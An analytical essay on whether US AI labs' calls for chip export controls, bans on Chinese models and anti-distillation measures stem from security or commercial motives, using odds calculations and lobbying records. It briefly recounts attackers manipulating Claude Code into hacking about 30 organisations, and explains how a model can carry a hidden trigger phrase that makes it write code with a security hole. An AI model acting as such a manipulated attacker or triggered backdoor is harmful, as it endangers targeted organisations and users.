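# Security or commercial advantage: what evidence could show why AI labs take the positions they do on China

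## What do AI labs ask for on China, and why is their motive hard to establish?

A few American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and are known in the field as labs. Their closest foreign competitors are Chinese, and since early 2025 some of the labs have urged the US government to hold those competitors back. They cite national security, arguing that AI already helps with hacking and espionage and that they expect it to matter far more in war. But the labs also sell AI, and a measure that holds back the Chinese military can also hold back a Chinese rival. A lab might support such a measure because it expects fewer military, intelligence or safety dangers (a security motive) or more revenue, lower costs or weaker competitors (a commercial motive). The labs say their motive is security, but critics in both countries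 suspect it is commercial.

### Three kinds of policy

The labs' requests concern chips, Chinese models and copying. Export controls forbid companies to send certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence to do so. Here they cover the specialised chips that supply most of the computing power (compute) behind AI, and the machines that make those chips. Anthropic has asked for tighter controls in a 2025 submission to the government, in Senate testimony and in several essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a March 2025 proposal to the White House, OpenAI asked for limits on where people may use Chinese models. Many of these are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Anthropic has also called on policymakers to disrupt Chinese "distillation attacks". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which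 can copy some of its abilities. In July 2026 the company also cited distillation as a reason for tighter export controls, as Seth reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026).

Amodei's latest case for these measures is part of an argument for slowing AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies needed time to make their models safe. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes him as saying that democracies can slow only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei fears that if democracies slow by more, those projects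 will go ahead without the precautions that American companies take. He also fears that, even if nothing goes wrong, the projects could enable China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

A longer lead would therefore leave more time for safety work, and Amodei asked Washington to lengthen it. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted the government to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times adds distillation to the list and quotes his estimate that the measures could widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". The security argument is coherent, but that lead belongs largely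 to companies such as Anthropic, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which followed in November, Amodei rejected a halt to AI development, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He asked the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and welcomed a planned hotline with China for reporting incidents. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, all concerning chips or the equipment to make them. Mowshowitz also reports Amodei's answer to the objection that slowing down would let China win: the United States has other ways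 to restrain China, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Tarun Chhabra, who heads national security at Anthropic, gave the company's reasons at greater length in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) calls access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Chhabra argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and work with the military and intelligence services, and that state policy channels commercial AI into the armed forces. The main example was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that the company believes to be Chinese and state-sponsored manipulated Anthropic's Claude Code tool into attacking about 30 organisations, and the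 AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The campaign is good evidence that AI matters for espionage, but because the attackers used an American model, it supports limits on access to American models more directly than limits on chips.

In Anthropic's security testimony, Chhabra recommended stricter chip controls, wider controls on chipmaking equipment coordinated with allies, restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of computing power and leading American models, and a voluntary framework with allies for "trusted AI". The framework would build agreement on the security risks of Chinese models. Chhabra also expected it to strengthen the preference for American models in allied markets, which would be a commercial benefit.

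### The dispute over motive

Critics answered the September essay within two days. China's commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, Stan reported. Xiao Qian, a vice dean at Tsinghua University's institute for the international governance of AI, argued in the Global Times that Chinese open-source models were challenging Anthropic on cost, performance and popularity with developers, and that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect his company's advantage. Liu Shaoshan, who directs work on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, told the same newspaper that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people see AI as the technology that will determine national security. That status, Liu argued, makes the company more important to policymakers, raises barriers to competitors and lifts its valuation.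 Liu's argument implies that Anthropic gains from talk of danger even if Washington never passes a rule.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya posted on the day the essay came out that Amodei "makes the case to stop open source" and to concentrate economic and technological power in Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026) reproduces the post. Palihapitiya did not mention China, but his complaint is indirectly relevant to it because many of the open models that compete with Anthropic's are Chinese.

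Everyone in this argument has something to gain. Amodei runs Anthropic, and Chhabra works there. In September the company was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and weaker Chinese competition would help it. Xiao and Liu work for institutes in China, whose AI industry the controls hold back, and they spoke to a state-run Chinese newspaper. Palihapitiya invests in technology companies, which can save money by building on free models instead of paying Anthropic.

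Any of them may still be right. Whether advanced chips would strengthen the Chinese military does not depend on whether Anthropic has rivals, and Xiao's employer has no bearing on whether Chinese models are taking Anthropic's customers. A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to check it against other evidence, and to give it less weight if nobody can check it.

A company's motive and a policy's merit are separate questions, because a lab could back a sound policy for profit or a harmful one out of sincere fear. Bauschard criticizes the September essay only on its merits. He asks which capabilities a Chinese lead would consist of, how long it would last, and how a better model would lead to military domination when a country also needs factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers to build weapons. He adds that an overwhelming American lead might provoke Beijing to act before the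 lead became permanent. These objections would still apply if Amodei had no financial stake. Motive matters for judging how far officials should trust a lab on matters they cannot inspect, and for predicting what the lab will do when security and profit conflict.

Sincerity and commercial interest can also go together. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei means what he writes, but that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, puts more weight on conviction. People in Washington or the San Francisco Bay Area easily believe that Amodei prefers democracy to authoritarianism and therefore wants democracies to dominate such a powerful technology. Analysts in Beijing look at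 balance sheets and polls instead. Zhang thinks they often miss the depth of the belief, but does not call their method wrong.

Commercial interest may shape even a sincere belief. A person whose company profits from an idea has reason to notice evidence for it and little reason to look for evidence against it, and a company organised around an idea tends to hire people who share it. Asking Amodei what he believes therefore cannot settle whether interest shaped his view, because he could answer honestly either way. It would help more to know whether Anthropic would still back the same policy if the profit disappeared.

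### Policies that serve both aims

Economists met this difficulty long before AI. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, wrote about laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they shut legal competitors for a day. Yandle argued that such ventures succeed best where a genuine public concern exists and its "solution" also moves money from one group to another. He later described the theory as "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. It fits the labs awkwardly in one respect, because a lab can be moralist and profiteer at once. In Yandle's story these are different people, and an observer can tell them apart by finding out who sells the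 liquor.

A company can profit from a rule without receiving any money from the government. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, model a dominant firm beside a fringe of small competitors. If something raises the competitors' costs, they produce less, the market price rises and the dominant firm earns more on each sale. At its existing output, the firm gains whenever the price rises by more than its own average cost. For a small change, the condition works out as

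$$\Delta AC_D < \Delta MC_F \times \frac{(1-\sigma)\,\varepsilon_s}{(1-\sigma)\,\varepsilon_s+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\Delta AC_D$ is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, $\Delta MC_F$ is the rise in what it costs the competitors to make one more unit, and $\sigma$ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities $\varepsilon_s$ and $\varepsilon$ measure how strongly the competitors' supply and the customers' demand respond to price. If the dominant firm has 60% of the market, $\varepsilon_s$ is 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the fraction is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. A rule that adds 10 cents to the competitors' cost per unit then raises the price by about 4.4 cents, and the dominant firm profits if the rule raises its own average cost by less than that.

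Salop and Scheffman include scarce inputs and government regulation among the ways a company can raise its rivals' costs, and a chip control is a regulation of a scarce input. The theory fits only loosely, because many Chinese labs give their models away, so controls would affect the models' quality and release dates more than their price. But its point about profit still applies well. A company that sells below cost to ruin a competitor loses money first, whereas one that raises its rivals' costs need not give up any profit, even in the short run. So a lab might show no loss from backing chip controls, whether it did so for money or for security.

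The opportunity to profit is still weak evidence of intent. In another Federal Trade Commission working paper, Coate and Kleit accepted that the strategy was valid in theory, but found that the facts of two well-known cases did not meet its requirements and judged its practical uses "extremely limited".

### How far an observation can move the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, puts a number on how little a lab's support for chip controls reveals. In its odds form, with S for a security motive, C for a commercial motive and E for the observation, it reads

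$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(C\mid E)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(C)}\times\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid C)}$$

An observation multiplies the odds of one motive over the other by its probability under the first motive divided by its probability under the second. Evidence discriminates between the motives when it is clearly more likely under one than the other, so that this ratio is far from 1.

This example uses illustrative numbers that nobody has measured. Security and commercial motives start out equally likely, and a lab would back chip controls with probability 0.9 if its motive were security and 0.8 if it were commercial. Seeing the lab back them then raises the probability of a security motive from 50% to about 53%. Ten independent observations of this strength would raise it to about 76%, but ten essays and testimonies from one company mostly restate one decision, so the repetition hardly helps.

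An action that a company takes for a stated reason, at a real loss to itself, can move the odds much further. If the probability of the action is 0.5 under a security motive and 0.1 under a commercial one, seeing it multiplies the odds of a security motive by 5. If a lab had the same chance to act and declined, even odds of a security motive would fall to 0.5/0.9, or 1 to 1.8.

The strength of this evidence depends on whether the loss is real. Suppose a lab turns away paying customers who were also copying its model. Refusing them protects future revenue, so a purely commercial lab might do it with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1, which lowers the ratio from 5 to 1.25. An outsider who thinks this hidden benefit is as likely to exist as not should average the two probabilities, which gives 0.25 and a ratio of 2.

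| Observation (illustrative numbers) | Probability, security motive | Probability, commercial motive | Odds for security, from even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab backs chip controls | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 to 1 |
| Costly action, no hidden benefit | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 to 1 |
| Same action, hidden benefit as likely as not | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 to 1 |
| Same action, hidden benefit certain | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 to 1 |

The calculation compares a lab motivated only by security with one motivated only by commercial advantage, but a real lab may have both motives. Such a lab would probably accept small losses for the sake of security but refuse large ones, so the size of a loss matters as well as whether there is one.

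Anthropic's leaders say the company has borne such losses. Amodei wrote in November that it had at many points given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic's ban on customers with majority-Chinese owners put national security ahead of "our near-term profit interest". But a near-term loss doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because a company with purely commercial aims will also forgo profit this year to weaken a rival next year. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances. A forced action is about equally probable under either motive, so it provides little evidence for one over the other.

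## Do the labs' recommendations follow their own chip supply, revenue and rivals?

The details of what a lab asks for on chip controls can reveal more about its motive than its general support for them, which reveals little. A lab chooses which countries a rule should cover, what exceptions to allow and which bills to back, and some of those choices would help its business while others would hurt it. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai suggest reading Amodei's call for tighter chip controls in light of Anthropic's influence. To turn that suggestion into a test, one can list how each policy would affect a lab's chip supply, revenue and rivals, and then check whether the lab favors the policies that would benefit it.

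| Policy | Lab's chip supply | Lab's revenue | Chinese rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chip sales to China | May rise | No direct effect | Slower progress |
| Limits on chip sales to other countries | May rise at home | Less capacity abroad | Harder to smuggle or rent chips |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | No direct gain | No direct effect | Slower progress, after some years |
| Ban on using Chinese models | No effect | Rises if customers switch | Fewer customers |
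| Export limits on the lab's own models | No effect | Falls | Less access to American models |

If a lab backed only the policies that were profitable for it, that would be weak evidence of a commercial motive, since most of those policies also serve security. Support for a detail it has no business reason to want would be evidence against that motive, much as a costly action is.

### How a ban on chip sales could free chips for American labs

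Nvidia, an American company, designs many of the most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Factories and memory suppliers cannot expand quickly, so during a shortage the number of chips is nearly fixed for a year or more. If the US government bars Chinese buyers, Nvidia cuts the price or the waiting time to sell the chips they would have bought to other customers, including American cloud companies and labs.

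How much they gain depends on supply. Suppose China buys a share $s$ of all advanced chips. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how strongly the other buyers' demand responds to price, and $\eta$ how strongly supply responds. For a small $s$, ordinary supply-and-demand algebra gives the fraction $F$ of the barred chips that goes to other buyers:

$$F=\frac{(1-s)\,\varepsilon}{(1-s)\,\varepsilon+\eta}$$

With illustrative values of 10% for $s$ and 1 for $\varepsilon$, other buyers get all the barred chips if supply is fixed ($\eta=0$), and the price falls by about 10%. If manufacturers can easily adjust output ($\eta=4$), they respond mostly by making fewer chips, so other buyers get about 18% of the barred chips and the price falls by about 2%.

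The gain can also disappear for practical reasons. Chinese firms may rent the same chips in a third country, so their demand remains. An American lab may lack the electricity to run more chips, or a buyer in the Gulf may outbid it. The gain also depends on the type of chip. Before April 2025, Nvidia sold China the H20, a weaker chip that met earlier export limits. A leading American lab would hardly want finished H20s, so it would gain only once Nvidia used the same manufacturing capacity to make better chips.

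Anthropic would feel much of the effect indirectly. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* describes three large contracts, for Amazon's chips, for Google's chips and for SpaceX data centres that use Nvidia's. Only the SpaceX contract depends on Nvidia, although TSMC could also use spare capacity to make chips for Google and Amazon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more compute. Even a 2% price cut on that whole amount would be worth $16 billion, though existing contracts may fix much of the price.

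Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, on 26 October. According to Zhou's summary in *The China Clause* (2026), the company warns investors that American restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment have already affected how suppliers allocate chips around the world, and that further changes could alter the price and terms of its computing power. This confirms that Anthropic has a financial stake in the restrictions, but not that it profits from them. Companies list risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over any they leave out, so a benefit would be unlikely to appear there.

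Zhou's summary also describes a case in which export controls hurt Anthropic. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for all customers and restored it after the government lifted the restrictions. The company warns that this could happen again, for longer or to more models.

### Anthropic's submission on the Diffusion Rule

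The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have sorted countries into three tiers for chip sales: few restrictions for close allies, limits for most other countries, and strict controls for adversaries such as China. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), submitted to the Commerce Department on 29 April, supported the rule and urged the Trump administration not to pause it. The administration withdrew the rule in May, just before companies had to comply.

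Anthropic gave both security and commercial reasons. It expected powerful AI as early as late 2026, feared that rivals would turn it into a weapon, and warned that Chinese companies were buying chips through shell companies in third countries. But it also wrote that "the compute available to American labs is constrained by supply". It argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build data centres both in the United States and overseas in the near term, and that the rule would ensure the construction happened "in America and by American firms".

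Keeping chips from the Chinese military requires secure data centres, but it does not obviously require American companies such as Anthropic to own them. Anthropic did argue for building data centres in the United States on security grounds, because the country might otherwise come to depend on foreign ones, as it already depends on foreign factories for advanced chips. Even so, its case for limiting chip sales to third countries is about as consistent with wanting more chips for itself as with fearing smuggling.

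The changes that Anthropic wanted fit its interests less neatly. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary that the company published the next day, lists three:

- Middle-tier countries with secure data centres could obtain more chips if their governments signed agreements to prevent smuggling.
- Fewer purchases would escape review. Under the rule, a buyer in a middle-tier country could order the equivalent of 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and a smuggler could place several orders just below that size.
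- The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, would get more money.

The agreements would send more chips abroad and leave fewer for American labs, so a company that cared only about its own supply had little reason to propose them. A lower threshold would hinder smugglers and free some chips, so it fits either a security or a commercial motive. More money for enforcement would cost Anthropic nothing. The submission also recommended export restrictions on the trained parameters, or weights, of certain models. Those restrictions could have applied to Anthropic's own models, although a company that never releases its weights would lose less from them than one that does.

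Nvidia had the opposite interest from Anthropic because it sold chips to China. Anthropic applauded the government's April 2025 decision to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, for which Chinese firms had just placed orders worth $16 billion. Nvidia ridiculed the stories in Anthropic's submission about smugglers who hid processors in a fake pregnancy bump and packed chips with live lobsters. A spokesperson told CNBC that American firms should focus on innovation rather than tell "tall tales".

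Anthropic's references partly support Nvidia. The pregnancy story involved about 200 Intel processors for ordinary personal computers. In another case Anthropic cited, smugglers sent China 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $230 each. An H100 cost about $23,500 at the submission's prices, so these were almost certainly not advanced AI chips. A better example was a Singapore prosecution over an alleged $390 million scheme, which by Anthropic's account moved servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. Anthropic had a serious point about smuggling but added weak examples to it, which an advocate might do for either security or commercial reasons.

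Nvidia's side also has a security argument. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that excessive controls cut off revenue that American technology companies need to develop their next products, but accepts that sales to China help the country catch up. Nvidia and Anthropic each took the position you would expect from its finances, so their dispute gives little evidence of whether either company is acting from conviction or self-interest.

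### Does a ban on Chinese models fit the harm?

Another test is to compare the harm OpenAI names in its request about Chinese models with the remedy it asks for. If the remedy is much broader than the harm requires, commercial advantage is one possible explanation for the extra breadth.

Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, made the request in a proposal he sent to the White House on 13 March (Lehane, 2025). The proposal kept the three tiers but moved many more countries into the first. It listed security requirements that could apply to data centres in those countries, including a ban on Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's chips, and on Chinese "models that violate user privacy and create security risks". That wording could cover every Chinese model, on the assumption that they all do this, or only the ones that do.

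Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, found it unclear whether OpenAI meant DeepSeek's online service, its downloadable models or both. The privacy argument depends on which it meant. Messages sent through the online service go to a Chinese company, and Lehane pointed out that Chinese law can force it to hand over user data. If another company runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the messages can stay there. A rule to protect privacy could therefore ban the service and still allow the downloaded models.

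Lehane's stronger argument was that the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models "to cause harm". Running an altered model on a private server would not remove the danger, because a developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a certain phrase and then write code with a hidden security hole. Nobody can yet rule out such a trigger by inspecting the model. But Lehane made this argument about critical infrastructure and other high-risk uses, presumably including power grids and hospitals. It supports a ban in those places, as well as the government testing of foreign models for back doors that he proposed elsewhere in the same document. It gives little reason to stop a shop from using a DeepSeek model to sort its email.

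The other harms are even weaker reasons to ban use of the models. Lehane mentioned theft of intellectual property, but any copying of an American model would happen while a Chinese lab trains its own, before customers use the new model. He also objected that DeepSeek's models more readily give instructions for crimes such as identity fraud, but a criminal can run a downloaded model at home, whatever the rules for data centres.

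These harms don't explain the full breadth of the request. The extra breadth would help OpenAI, because data centres that offer free Chinese models compete with its paid service, but it could also reflect caution. A regulator may prefer a simple ban to a rule that makes inspectors sort thousands of uses by danger, particularly when no test can prove a model clean. The request was also one line in a list of ideas, so OpenAI may have drafted it carelessly. Overall, the mismatch favours a commercial motive, but the likelihood ratio is perhaps nearer to 2 than to 10.

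Most of the proposal's other requests would also benefit OpenAI. Lehane asked Washington to override state AI laws, protect the use of copyrighted works for training, help finance data centres and buy more AI, and he invoked competition with China throughout. If Chinese developers could use all data and American companies lost their copyright exemption, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". An exception was the idea of requiring AI companies to give public universities "meaningful amounts of compute". Lehane was open about the commercial aim, recommending that export policy be viewed through "a commercial growth lens" and that American AI's market share be expanded as far as possible.

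### Bills that help American buyers and bills that do not

Proposals in Congress differ in what they would do for American chip buyers, so a lab's choice among them can help show whether its position follows its own chip supply. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 offered those buyers the most. Senator Jim Banks (2026) said it would give American firms a "right of first refusal" on advanced chips before a chipmaker could sell them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The Act passed the Senate, but Congress dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

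The three bills that Amodei supports would do less for a lab's own chip supply. According to a summary by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to certify each licence for advanced chips to countries of concern and notify Congress 30 days ahead. The bill, which Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced in April 2026, would also write into law a ban on exporting the most capable chips to adversaries and speed up exports to allies for trusted American companies. Faster exports to allies would, if anything, leave fewer chips for buyers at home.

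The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would make exporters equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location. That would help officials find smuggled chips, but it would free some supply for American labs only if smugglers stopped buying chips. The MATCH Act would keep chipmaking machines from China, which would not give American labs any more chips. It could even tighten supply, because Chinese companies that cannot make good chips at home have more reason to buy or smuggle foreign ones.

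A lab's own need for chips therefore does not easily explain its support for equipment controls. Anthropic has asked for them repeatedly, and Lehane suggested extending controls to components for making advanced chips. But such controls still slow Chinese rivals, so the support could reflect either security concerns or a wish for weaker competitors. A Chinese factory without new machines falls behind over several years. This delay is slight evidence against the commercial motive, because a lab that wants to protect next year's sales would gain more from a ban on Chinese models.

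Support for OVERWATCH is also better evidence of a lab's motives now that the rules have changed. In January 2026 the Trump administration issued a rule on sales to China of the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip than the H20. Senator Jim Banks says the rule adopted the core principles of GAIN, which put American buyers first. If the rule works as he says, Chinese buyers no longer take chips that an American lab has tried and failed to buy. A ban would then gain a lab less supply than it would have in 2025, though it might still lower prices.

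By mid-November, none of the three bills was sure to become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed OVERWATCH in January (House Select Committee on China, *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology*, 2026). By July it had advanced versions of all three, and a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill was due to include them, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 17 November, Tiahrt was still urging Congress to pass the bill without provisions that would harm the AI chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

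### Companies with similar interests and different positions

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell access to closed models, compete with free Chinese ones and need more chips than they can get. If commercial interest alone decided policy, they should want the same things. Both want strict controls on China, but in spring 2025 they differed over other countries. Anthropic defended the Diffusion Rule's limits on them, while OpenAI's Lehane proposed to "eliminate country caps on compute" for a much larger first tier. At least one of the companies was not simply trying to keep chips in the United States. OpenAI may have expected to earn more from data centres abroad than it would lose from a tighter chip supply, or the two may have disagreed about how much smuggling the limits would stop.

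Microsoft buys huge numbers of chips and runs data centres around the world. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* contrasts Anthropic's support for stronger controls with the stance of Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft resisted controls that could limit its foreign business, but in November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that it backed the GAIN AI Act, which would put it ahead of Chinese buyers. Of the positions in the table below, Microsoft's two follow commercial interest most closely.

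Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all answered the same White House request for comments, according to Just Security's comparison of the replies. Google, itself an American cloud provider, complained that the Diffusion Rule disproportionately burdened such companies.

| Company | Chip controls on China | Diffusion Rule's limits on other countries | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighten | Keep, with changes | Allied framework on security risks |
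| OpenAI | Keep, perhaps widen | Remove for a larger first tier | Ban in data centres, scope unclear |
| Google | | Objected to the burden on cloud providers | |
| Meta | | | |
| Microsoft | Resisted tightening, then backed priority for American buyers | | |

An empty cell counts neither for nor against a company.

### Whether the position came before the rival

If a lab wanted controls before it had serious Chinese competitors, it can't have adopted that position in response to losing customers to them. Anthropic fits this description fairly well. In July 2023, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to chips, to keep its lead and keep the technology from bad actors. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that democracies block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and the equipment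 to make them. Both statements came before January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, the model that alarmed American companies.

Early support is weaker evidence against a chip-supply motive, because labs were already short of chips in 2023 and Anthropic could have gained from a ban even then. A far-sighted company might also want to hold back a competitor before it became dangerous.

Anthropic kept its position on export controls after the administration withdrew the Diffusion Rule. In July 2025 the company welcomed much of the White House's AI plan, but its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* still called strict export controls a crucial next step. What Anthropic says about past administrations has changed more than its policy. In April 2025 it defended a Biden rule while crediting the first Trump administration with laying the foundations. In December, Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told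 a Republican-led Senate that Biden's government had not acted decisively or quickly enough.

OpenAI asked for a ban on Chinese models less than two months after the release of R1, which Lehane cited as a sign that America's lead was narrowing. A company defending its sales would respond at such a moment, but so would one worried about security, because a manipulated model endangers few Americans until they start using it. The timing therefore adds little evidence about OpenAI's motive beyond the mismatch between the ban and the harms Lehane named.

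## Do the labs' treatment of Chinese customers and their lobbying match what they say?

Unlike asking Washington for restrictions, which costs a lab almost nothing, turning customers away loses it revenue. On 4 September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it does not offer its products, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It had already barred users in those places, but Chinese companies had kept their access through subsidiaries in other countries, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025).

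The new rule closed that loophole by basing access on ownership rather than location. A software company in Singapore with a Chinese parent lost access even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reports that the rule also covers customers who use Anthropic's Claude models through another company's cloud service.

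Anthropic gave both security and commercial reasons. It argued that Chinese law can compel companies to help the intelligence services, so a Chinese company's subsidiary might use Claude to build tools for the military. It also warned that these companies could distil its models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies.

### What the ban cost

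An unnamed Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that blocking sales to Chinese firms would have an effect on revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Outsiders cannot check the figure. Anthropic had reason to make the lost revenue look large to officials and small to investors, from whom it had raised $13 billion that week.

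By August 2025, Anthropic had annualised revenue of over $5 billion, up from about $1 billion at the start of the year. A loss of $200 million would be about 4% of that revenue, and $300 million about 6%. At that rate of growth, the company would make up a 4% loss in about a week.

The loss may have been smaller still. In April 2025 Anthropic had told the Commerce Department that a shortage of chips limited American labs' computing power. A lab that cannot serve everyone who wants its product can give a departing customer's capacity to someone else. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who focuses on the AI industry and has spent 15 years at international law firms in China, also thought the immediate effect might be modest. He told the news agency AFP that American providers already faced barriers in the Chinese market and that the affected companies were choosing local AI anyway, as RTÉ's *US AI giant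 Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* reports. If so, the ban cost Anthropic little revenue, but it also did little to keep AI from the Chinese military.

Chinese-owned companies that can no longer use Claude because of the ban may pay Alibaba or Moonshot instead, giving them revenue and experience. The Anthropic executive expected to lose some of the business to competitors. A wish to weaken Chinese rivals does not explain this effect well, because a lab that wanted only to hurt them would have done better to keep selling and undercut them.

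### Whether the ban protected Anthropic from copying

Anthropic might still have gained from refusing customers if they were copying Claude. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese labs of doing so on an industrial scale. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic traced this activity to the labs using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Anthropic published that September, reports far larger totals.

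| Chinese company | Exchanges, February 2026 report | Exchanges, September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

The periods differ, so the rows do not rank the companies by how fast they copied.

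OpenAI made similar accusations in a February 2026 letter to members of the House China Select Committee, which described "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" through new and disguised methods (Defense One, 2026). In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, writing that Chinese developers had been distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The advisory is strong corroboration if the agencies had their own evidence, but weaker if they relied on the labs' records, and Anthropic had shared technical indicators with the authorities.

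China denies the accusations. Its foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral practice that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and writes that labs routinely distil their own models. Its complaint is about the lack of permission and the use of fake accounts, which the commerce ministry's point about common practice does not address.

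If the accusations are true, they suggest that the ban gave Anthropic little protection and was a real sacrifice. A lab that opens fake accounts does not declare its owners, so a rule about ownership mostly removes customers who obey it. But without the ban, Alibaba could have bought access openly through a foreign subsidiary. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* reports that OpenAI, which still serves some Chinese-owned companies abroad, had to suspend users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation.

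OpenAI's response also shows that a narrower remedy existed. A lab worried only about copying could bar AI developers, monitor its other customers and suspend those it suspects of copying. Anthropic also barred Chinese-owned banks and shops, which are unlikely to train a competing model, though its argument about Chinese law applies to them too. The extra breadth of this ban loses Anthropic customers, whereas the extra breadth of the ban on Chinese models that OpenAI requested would have brought OpenAI customers. Anthropic may still have preferred a simple rule because it is easier to enforce.

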